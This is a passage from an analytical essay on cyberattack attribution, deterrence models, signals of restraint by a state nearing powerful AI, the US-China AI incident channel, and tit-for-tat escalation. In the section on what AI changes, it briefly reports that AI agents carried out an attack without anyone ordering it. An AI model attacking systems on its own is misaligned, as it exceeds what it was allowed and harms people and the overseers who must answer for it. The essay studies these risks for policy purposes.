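A's reputation also protects B when the evidence points to B. Suppose another kind of code appears in 60 per cent of B's attacks, but in only 5 per cent of A's attacks and 5 per cent of accidents. With the original probabilities, finding this code makes the government 84 per cent sure that B is guilty, so it retaliates. Once A has become more aggressive, finding the code makes the government only 75 per cent sure, so it does nothing. B can now attack without being punished in either case.

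This is the central result of the model that Baliga and colleagues built. Each possible attacker knows privately how much it would gain from attacking, *x*, measured against a loss of 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It attacks if *x* is greater than the difference between two probabilities:

(chance of punishment if it attacks) − (chance of punishment if nobody attacks).

The second term accounts for the chance that a state gets blamed for a false alarm. If the defender would probably punish a state even when it hasn't attacked, that state has less reason to hold back.

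The defender gains *y* by punishing a guilty state and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. In the power-grid example, *y* = 0.2, so a correct response gains 0.2, a mistaken one loses 0.8 and the threshold is 80 per cent. The defender would always rather not be attacked than be attacked and punish the right state.

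When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and all the others less. The others then face less punishment, so they attack more often. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga said that if Americans expected Russian hacking, China or even France could hack them and Russia would probably get the blame.

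This process has a limit. If B responded to its new cover by doubling its rate of attack, the government would again be 86 per cent sure when code pointed to B, and B would again face retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles into a single equilibrium. Suspicion depends on how often attackers strike relative to each other, so if they all double their attacks, each remains at least as suspect as before. In theories of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overwhelms the police, so a city can get stuck with either a lot of crime or a little.

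A defender should therefore not ignore minor adversaries. If it blamed every attack on the most hostile state, a weaker one could attack with impunity. Baliga and colleagues make this point in criticizing the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia.

They also find that the best states for an attacker to impersonate are aggressive ones and, less obviously, those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such a state is convincing. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* suggests that hackers may need mimicry less than soldiers do, because forensic clues don't reliably show who is responsible.

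The possibility of a false flag can also help a guilty state. If everyone knows that China is a tempting state to impersonate, real Chinese hackers can say that somebody impersonated them. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a spying operation against computers around the world, to China, but they could not rule out that another state was working from Chinese territory to mislead them. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate over such cases.

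### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that whether better tracing helps a defender deter attacks depends on what exactly improves.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks, with the attacker always identified correctly | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks of every kind, with identification no better or worse | Never weakens it |
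| Failing to notice attacks that it would have noticed but not punished correctly | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to trace | Can weaken it |
| Getting more certainty from evidence that was already enough for retaliation | Can weaken it |

The last row is the strangest. A numerical example from the paper shows how it can happen. In it, North Korea is the only possible attacker. Three-quarters of its attacks appear to come from North Korean servers, but when there has been no attack, the United States still gets the same signal a quarter of the time. The United States retaliates if it is more than half sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea would attack unless doing so raised its chance of punishment by at least a third.

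Neither side can make the same choice every time. If the United States always retaliated after the signal, North Korea would never attack, and every signal would be a false alarm. If it never retaliated, North Korea would always attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, so after a signal the probability that it has attacked is exactly one-half. The United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals.

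American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks, all of which would previously have produced only the server signal. The server signal alone is now more likely to be a false alarm, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but only a third of the time when it sees the server signal alone. North Korea's attacks rise from a quarter of its opportunities to a third.

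The other harmful change can do even more damage. In a second invented example, Iran is the defender and retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. At first Iran retaliates against whichever state the evidence points to, which deters both Israel and Saudi Arabia from some attacks.

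Suppose better sensors then detect the Israeli attacks that Iran used to miss, but the attacks look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia becomes too weak to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Because some of those extra attacks look Israeli, evidence against Israel becomes too weak as well. In the new equilibrium, both states attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a National Interest essay on the same research, concludes that getting worse at attribution can sometimes improve deterrence. If the United States had been unable to detect the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise, for instance, it could have been more confident that a detected intrusion from the region was Iraqi. The conclusion is correct about deterrence, but it is a poor reason to reduce detection, because the model treats an attack as equally harmful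 whether or not it is detected, while engineers in a real network can remove an intruder they discover.

Both harmful effects also depend on attackers having some idea of how good the defender's detection is. If North Korea had not learned about the snippet, it would have had no reason to change its behaviour, and the United States could only have benefited from finding it.

### Deciding the response in advance

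The defender in these examples chooses its response after the attack, when the damage is done and its main remaining worry is a mistaken response. It therefore retaliates too little to deter the next attacker. It can do better by committing to a policy beforehand, for example by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it.

Baliga and colleagues show that the best commitment makes every attacker attack less often or equally often, though it can mean retaliating less when the evidence is ambiguous. In one of their examples, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either strong or ambiguous evidence. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. This policy deters attackers that had little to gain. The chance that ambiguous evidence reflects an attack therefore falls from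 one in two to one in four, so retaliating on that evidence would mostly punish the innocent.

This is an argument against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is responsible, as the case of the strike team sent to Abu Dhabi shows. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that a government should react "super aggressively" once the evidence meets its standard of proof, and that otherwise it might do better to back off.

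An extra threat deters most when the adversary's attacks are easy to trace or when it is close to deciding against an attack. A state that will attack regardless is a poor target for threats, however dangerous it is, so the best commitment doesn't single out the most hostile states.

Baliga and colleagues find that a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence in their model, while a weaker one can undermine it by tempting the defender to respond mildly when it is unsure who attacked. They take this as some support for the spirit of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against a devastating cyberattack. This is their least convincing result as a guide to policy, because the game ends when the defender retaliates, so nobody can strike back. They also concede that the model leaves out the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons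 seem normal.

### How hard attribution is in practice

Many specialists think attribution is a smaller obstacle than this discussion implies. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) compare it to detective work. One team examines how the intruder got in, another reconstructs the whole operation, and senior officials judge who was behind it and why. Each stage reduces the uncertainty without removing it, so Rid and Buchanan object to treating attribution as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

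How far investigators get depends partly on how hard they try. They can't pursue every intrusion, and Rid and Buchanan observe that the amount of damage often determines how much effort a case gets. A company may not bother to trace a break-in that did no obvious harm. A government that had lost part of its power grid would assign its best investigators, and its allies would probably help. The many small attacks that nobody traced are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a large one. Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales*, also argues that deterrence is more feasible against large attacks than the attribution problem suggests.

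In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Lin writes that investigators can look beyond the traces in a computer to evidence such as human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. He adds that an attacker can't be confident of staying hidden from all of these, and that this risk makes deterrence possible. An attacker that wants to force a concession also has to let the victim know what it wants, which may narrow the list of suspects considerably. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at identifying attackers and have attributed much of the significant activity.

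That record may overstate their ability to identify attackers. A 2022 paper for a workshop at Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA) points out that American attribution has been good against attackers who don't much care about being caught, or may even want to be. A state planning a grave attack while hoping to avoid war would care a great deal. Nobody can count the attacks that investigators missed or blamed on the wrong party, so a long list of attributed attacks cannot show how often attribution fails.

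Answers about an attack also become less certain as the questions become more important. Rid and Buchanan note that technical evidence may establish how an intruder got in, but judgements about motive rest much more on assumptions. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that even when the attacker is correctly identified, it may be hard to say how much of the harm they are to blame for, because a cyber operation goes through several stages, can serve several purposes and does its harm indirectly. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial*, the distinction between governments and criminals is also becoming less clear, which makes it harder to tell whether a state is responsible.

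Attribution is probably good enough to make a large attack risky for the attacker. A government needs more certainty than that before it retaliates. A 50 per cent chance of being identified might deter an attacker, but a government should not retaliate when it is only 50 per cent sure who attacked it.

### What AI changes

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, fear that AI will make attribution much harder. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because satellites and forensic tests would reveal who had launched an attack. AI could lead to weapons that are very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that spread for a long time before anyone falls ill, and could also produce disinformation to hide the culprit. Generous and colleagues base these concerns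 on reasoning and offer no measurements of how often AI has kept investigators from identifying an attacker.

Evidence from actual attacks is limited and mixed. Google found automated attacks easy to notice, but recognising Artex did little to help identify who was using it.

In the power-grid example, suppose A and B start using similar AI tools, so that code resembling A's appears in 60 per cent of B's attacks instead of 30. The government's confidence in A's guilt then falls from 75 to 65 per cent. If AI attacks are easy to notice and hard to tell apart, the defender could detect more attacks and deter fewer, as happened with the sensors in the Iranian example. Cheap tools may also add suspects. An AI agent can attack without anyone ordering it to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and investigators would have to consider that explanation too.

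AI may also help investigators by searching logs or comparing code faster than people can. It is unclear whether this will outweigh the advantages AI gives attackers, and the answer could differ between a criminal gang using a public tool and a government that builds its own.

### What proof the norm should require

The norm does not specify how sure the victim must be of the attacker's identity before retaliating. The results on commitment support a high standard, because a defender can ignore ambiguous evidence and still deter attacks, but only if it reliably retaliates when the evidence is strong. A norm that only forbids early force does not commit a government to retaliate. A government that adopted the norm and then found reasons not to respond to clear attacks would be restrained but would not deter attacks.

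The standard should probably also limit how much a suspect's reputation counts. Walzer would not let a rival's bad record justify a first strike, and there is a case for similar caution after an attack. One way to limit reputation's role is to require evidence that is at least ten times as likely if the suspect did it as under any other explanation. In the power-grid example, the code resembling A's work would fail this test whatever A's reputation, because it is less than three times as likely in an attack by A as in one by B. The code pointing to B would pass, because it is twelve times as likely in an attack by B as under either alternative. B could no longer rely on A's reputation to shift the blame, and an outsider would find it harder to use that reputation to start a war.

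Under the stricter test, however, A would escape punishment even when the government was 87.5 per cent sure that A was guilty. If A knew this, it could attack more freely for as long as investigators found only the weaker kind of code. The stricter test therefore makes most sense when investigators can expect to find stronger evidence with time, and when the victim can keep its systems running while they look.

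The requirement that the act be visible raises a different problem, because publishing the evidence lets others check the accusation but also shows attackers which traces to remove or plant next time. Western governments already publicly attribute attacks as part of their efforts to deter them, according to RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. According to the paper for the workshop at Columbia SIPA, an American deterrence policy might lead other countries to declare their own, and some that are very poor at attribution may have to pretend they are better at it. Such a country would find it much harder to keep pretending if it had to show others its evidence before using force.

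## Signals of restraint before any attack

A government's high standard of proof for striking first reassures an innocent rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it. Otherwise the rival must plan for a government that may strike on a guess, and when forces are vulnerable, fear of such a strike can be enough to start a war. But a promise not to strike first is hard to believe, because a government planning a surprise attack also has good reason to make that promise.

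Schelling argued that every deterrent threat must carry an assurance that the state making it will hold back if its adversary does. Parading missiles can make the threat more believable, but it may also weaken the assurance.

### What makes a promise believable

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. It sinks costs when it gives up something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops does some of both, since the money spent cannot be recovered and the army is better placed to fight.

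Fearon studied threats, where a government wants to show that it will fight. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A costly signal is an action that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Suppose that by withdrawing tanks from a border, a purely defensive state loses 10 in security, while a state that hopes to invade loses 40 because it gives up the invasion. If either would gain 25 from being trusted, only the defensive state will withdraw its tanks. Kydd thought that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West in this way, notably with his 1988 announcement that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe.

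The signal fails if the would-be invader gains enough from deception. If it expected its victim to disarm in response, being trusted might be worth 60 to it, and it would withdraw the tanks and bring them back later.

### When words alone inform

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a private statement can be informative even when the sender spends no money and stakes no public reputation on it. In the autumn of 1876, for example, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck tactfully replied that Germany could not guarantee its neutrality, and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

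Russia had reason to believe the reply because sending it was risky for Germany. A state that receives a threat may arm, look for new allies or even strike first. If Germany had cared little about Austria, it would not have risked its relations with Russia for a bluff. Trager compares this to a job applicant's claim to have flown planes. An employer might doubt the claim if the experience only brought a higher salary, but has more reason to believe it if the job is flying planes, because an applicant who lied might crash.

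This argument about threats applies poorly to promises of restraint. A false threat hurts the bluffer if the rival believes it and prepares, but a false reassurance helps an attacker because a rival that believes it relaxes. Trager also finds that a state ready to fight may hide its resolve to catch the other side unprepared, so friendly words before a crisis are weak evidence of peaceful aims.

A promise not to attack is some evidence that a state does not plan to extort concessions, because extortion depends on the rival's fear and a convincing promise would reduce it. The promise is no evidence against a planned surprise attack. Talk can also help when most governments are peaceful, as in the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

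### A state close to powerful AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a case in which deception could bring very large gains. The United States may be the first to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments may fear that this would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way by any means it chose and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States could gain one. They ask how the United States could persuade the rival that waiting would be safe.

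In the model, state A is about to gain the advantage and state B is its rival. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The game has three steps.

1. A chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. A war costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has waited, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive A gains *V* by doing so, a restrained A gains nothing, and B suffers a loss greater than *c*.

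If A never exploits its advantage, both sides end with a payoff of zero, apart from any loss from sending the signal. Suppose that each side would lose 30 in a war, and that if an aggressive A dominated B, A would gain 50 and B would lose 100. Without a signal, B does better to attack if it thinks A is more than 30 per cent likely to be aggressive.

A sunk cost cannot help B tell the two types apart. An aggressive A would pay up to 80 to be trusted, because it would then avoid a war that costs 30 and gain 50. A restrained A would pay only 30. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Giving up tanks, in Kydd's example, avoids this problem because an invader loses more by it, whereas a sum of money costs both types the same. Instalment costs, which A pays later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

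Tying hands works better. Suppose A arranges to lose *m* only if it exploits its advantage. If *m* is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing from domination. Both types accept the penalty, and B can safely wait, although it still does not know which type it faces.

For the signal to separate the two types, an aggressive A must prefer an immediate war to accepting the penalty. In the basic model it never does, since it could accept, leave its advantage unused and lose nothing. Patell and Guest therefore add a loss, *r*, that only an aggressive A suffers if it leaves the advantage unused, perhaps because it dreads the day B catches up. The signal can then separate the types if

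*m* ≥ *V* + *c* and *r* ≥ *c*.

With these numbers, the penalty must be at least 80, and the dread must be at least 30, which is as bad as a war. If A is restrained, it can accept such a large penalty because it never expects to incur it.

Separation leads to war when A is aggressive, because A's refusal to signal reveals its type and B immediately attacks. When *r* is small, a penalty that restrains both types keeps the peace without revealing which type A is. Governments that want to avoid war should therefore care more about whether a commitment would bind an aggressive leader than about whether it would expose one.

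There are two reasons to doubt that a real commitment would bind. First, a penalty that is large by today's standards might seem trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. Second, a restrained government might become aggressive or lose power to one that was, which is the "type shift" problem. They calculate that B will attack despite the signal if the chance of such a change is greater than the cost of war divided by B's loss from domination, which is again 30 per cent here. But a penalty that outweighs an aggressive government's gain would also deter a government that turned aggressive later, so this result also requires the new government to value domination even more.

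The model also assumes that a preventive war stops A for good. But Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid on Osirak. A rival that expected the United States to rebuild its data centres in secret would have less reason to attack, and so need less reassurance.

Doubt also makes reassurance easier. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that A will get it if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then exploit it. The combined risk is about 34 per cent, so B attacks. If a few gestures of restraint lower the last figure from 80 to 70 per cent, the combined risk falls to about 29 per cent and B waits. Patell and Guest think real governments are much more likely to have doubts like these than to be certain of American domination, and this is the best argument for trying modest measures.

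### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest suggest using several measures together, because each is weak alone. The last three measures in the table are speculative and well outside normal security policy.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | Voters may not mind, and a dominant state may not care |
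| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact may show whether aims are changing | Assurances cost nothing to give |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would refuse to help overpower another state | Training is unreliable and the owner can alter the model |
| Limits built into AI chips | Models would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
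| Leaders with a record of restraint | Rivals can study their careers | Great power may change them |
| More congressional control over force and covert action | More people could object to a first strike | Legal definitions may not cover an AI attack |
| Assets in escrow | The country would forfeit them if it attacked | It might seize them back, or find them trivial |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They could not start a war | Someone could deceive their sensors |
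| Automatic damage to the country's own assets if it strikes first | Leaders could not cancel the punishment | A false alarm could trigger it |

A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so this wording might not cover it. A rival might also take tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes as a sign that alarming weapons are on the way.

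With escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. The United States could wait for the repayment date and then attack, so Patell and Guest look for an asset that it could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. They suggest AI chips in a country outside US control, which American firms could operate remotely and the host country could destroy. This addresses the timing problem, but it gives the host, or anyone who bribes or threatens it, power over the chips.

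Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, called active shields, would build a first-move norm into hardware. A country would need enough of its arsenal to be active shields that its remaining weapons could not carry out a first strike, and rivals would need a way to check this. The shields would also have to detect a hostile act. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that disables itself on entering another country's airspace has a simpler task, because it only has to detect its own location.

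Patell and Guest argue that the United States would itself gain from avoiding a preventive war, so signaling restraint would not merely be a concession to rivals. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this made them less able to win a nuclear war. A no-first-use pledge follows the same logic when a country stores its warheads in a way that backs it up. Restraint is harder to verify with AI, however, because models are easy to copy and hard to inspect, whereas missiles can be counted and watched.

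### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

Some measures are meant to prevent misunderstandings without reducing a rival's strength. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders had a written text to consider.

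The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what the aircraft did next.

Before 1972, American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea, and several ships collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of that year required ships to keep clear of one another, signal their movements and stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, and serious incidents became less common. An aimed gun also became better evidence of hostile intent, because crews had largely stopped aiming at passing ships just to harass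 them.

### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American negotiator, said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

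The announcement left out most of what an official would need to know to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

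Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage") gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue.

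Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, advises judging the agreement as a confidence-building measure like those of the Cold War, not as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. The agreement does not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. As a confidence-building measure, a channel can be worth having even if it reveals nothing about either side's long-term aims. But it has to work in a crisis, and the two countries' record on that is poor.

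China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China also suspended meetings held under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea, and the meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A government that cuts off communication to show anger loses it when an accident is most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

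Military contacts had improved by late 2026. US and Chinese officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and met again in Shanghai that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel can build on these talks, but rules for ships are easier to make because both crews can usually see whose ship is whose.

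### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit. Sisson argues that only humans should be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines, meaning stated limits that carry the threat of a response if crossed. These would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

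Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words for very different degrees of automation. An officer who approves targets one by one and an officer who switches on a system for a week could both claim to be in control. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen lacks such a definition.

Rules requiring human approval for AI attacks on nuclear command networks would be hard to verify, since a victim that finds an AI agent in its network cannot see whether a human sent it. They could still be useful, because fewer accidents would happen if both militaries followed them. But a government might then be quicker to treat an intrusion as deliberate, which would make a malfunctioning agent more dangerous to everyone.

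Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents is meant for cases where one side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other side might mistake the response for an attack. The Straits Times reports that a government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

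### What a notification can prove

A message saying "that was our system, but nobody ordered the attack" proves that the sender knows about the incident and is willing to admit a connection to it, but it cannot by itself prove that nobody gave the order, because a government that ordered the attack could send the same message to delay retaliation.

How much the victim learns from the message depends on how often a guilty government would send it. Suppose the victim thinks an attack is equally likely to have been accidental or ordered. If 90 per cent of governments would send the message in either case, receiving it doesn't change the odds. If 90 per cent of innocent governments but only 45 per cent of guilty ones would send it, perhaps because the guilty would rather deny any connection, the probability of an accident rises from 50 to 67 per cent. That may be enough to justify waiting for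 more evidence, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance that the sender ordered the attack.

The channel also makes silence informative. On the same numbers, a government that hears nothing should be 85 per cent sure that the attack was deliberate. This is dangerous if the other side is merely slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and that Beijing may need days to agree on a response before anyone will talk. If only half of innocent governments could reply in time, the probability of a deliberate attack after silence would be just 52 per cent. The two sides would therefore benefit from agreeing on how quickly to expect an answer, and on a first message that a duty officer can send without waiting for the leadership.

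A notification is more convincing when it includes something a guilty sender would be reluctant to give away. The sender could list the servers the agent is using, provide a way to shut the agent down, and hand over logs that investigators can compare with their own. A guilty government could forge logs, but it would have to make them match records it could not see. A notification is also more convincing if it arrives before the agent has done any harm, because an attacker that relies on surprise would ruin its own operation by warning the victim. An attacker that has already done its damage loses little by calling it an accident.

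## How the answer to a first act spreads or ends a conflict

A government that has waited for a hostile act and identified the attacker must still decide how hard to hit back, and a first-move norm sets no limit on that. A weak response may invite another attack, but a harsh one may provoke the other side to retaliate, and the two could end up fighting over an accident if the original act was unintended.

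### Ladders and thresholds

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn compared a worsening conflict to climbing a ladder, which governments can also climb down. His ladder had 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Large conventional war was only the twelfth. Planners could use the ladder to ask which side would have the advantage on each rung, since a side that is losing on one may climb to another where it expects to do better.

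Schelling was more interested in where escalation would stop, and argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that limits hold best at conspicuous thresholds, which both sides can recognise without discussing them. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "a little gas" leaves each side to guess how much and where. During the Korean War, American bombers generally stopped at the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China, and Chinese aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan, though no treaty required this. A line forty miles beyond the river would have been much harder to keep, because China would have had no reason to expect the bombers to stop there again.

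If Schelling was right, the kind of response can matter more than the damage it does. A government that answers a cyberattack with a single missile crosses a conspicuous threshold, even if the missile does less harm than the cyberattack did. Cyber conflict has few such thresholds. Killing people is one and destroying equipment may be another, but there is no obvious stopping point between disabling ten servers and disabling a thousand.

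Threats can discourage deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation, which nobody intends. The political scientist Barry Posen gave the best-known account of the inadvertent kind in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). NATO planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters during a conventional war, partly to protect its own shipping. The hunt could have sunk submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and Soviet leaders might have concluded that NATO was trying to disarm them before a nuclear attack. A government can reduce this danger by learning beforehand which targets its rival considers vital.

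Avoiding accidental escalation takes careful crews, a way to admit mistakes, and some willingness by the victim not to retaliate. But an accident and a deliberate attack may do the same damage, so a victim that leaves accidents unanswered will sometimes leave an attack unanswered too.

### Tit for tat after a mistake

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (hold back) or defect (attack). Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. The temptation to attack is therefore stronger than in the one-shot first-strike game, where a peaceful side attacked only out of fear. Repetition can make restraint worthwhile, because a player that attacks in one round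 may suffer for it in later ones.

A player using the "tit for tat" strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The player never attacks first and answers each attack with one of the same size. Tit for tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1978 and 1979, according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*. But the strategy handles mistakes badly. The table shows what happens when two players use it and one of them, A, attacks by accident.

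| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Attacks by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Retaliates | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Retaliates | 0 | 5 |

After the mistake, each player attacks only in reply to an attack, so both could claim to be keeping a first-move norm.

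The reprisals alternate until another error interrupts them. If the player due to retaliate holds back by mistake, peace returns. If the player due to cooperate attacks by mistake, both are now attacking, and they continue until one of them errs again. These two errors are equally likely, and any error during peace or mutual attack restarts the alternation. In a very long game with rare errors, the players therefore spend half their time alternating, at an average of 2.5 points each, a quarter at peace and a quarter attacking each other. Their long-run average is

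(1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25,

which is 25 per cent less than the 3 points they would get without errors. The mathematician Karl Sigmund told Discover that players who chose at random would do just as well. Making errors rarer doesn't raise the long-run average, because the errors that end a feud become rarer too.

### How much to forgive

A generous version of tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and sometimes cooperates after an attack as well. Let *q* be the probability that it forgives an attack. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the formula that Sigmund and his colleague Martin Nowak used for the best value of *q*:

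*q* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

A player scores 5 points (*T*) for attacking a player that cooperates, 3 (*R*) when both cooperate, 1 (*P*) when both attack, and 0 (*S*) for cooperating while the other attacks.

Each part of the formula limits forgiveness enough to deter a different kind of cheating. A player that attacks once and then goes back to cooperating gains *T* − *R*, or 2 points, from the attack. In the next round the victim retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the attacker then loses *R* − *S*, or 3 points. The attack brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. A player that attacks in every round gets 5 points when the victim forgives it and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating as long as *q* is at most 1/2. To deter both kinds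 of cheating, the victim can forgive at most one attack in three on average.

At that rate, a mistake leads to an average of two reprisals before a player chooses not to retaliate. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players.

The right amount of forgiveness depends on how much both sides value peace. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.6 points instead of 3, the victim could forgive only one attack in thirteen. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version in which the players take turns, as states often do when they exchange reprisals. There too, forgiveness helps players recover from errors. But others can exploit it if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and it fails in a population dominated by exploiters.

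Forgiveness is easier to exploit when it is predictable. "Tit for two tats" retaliates only after two attacks in a row, and Axelrod found that it would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, where it came 24th out of 63 because some other programs attacked in every other round. A government that publicly promised to overlook every first cyberattack would invite similar treatment.

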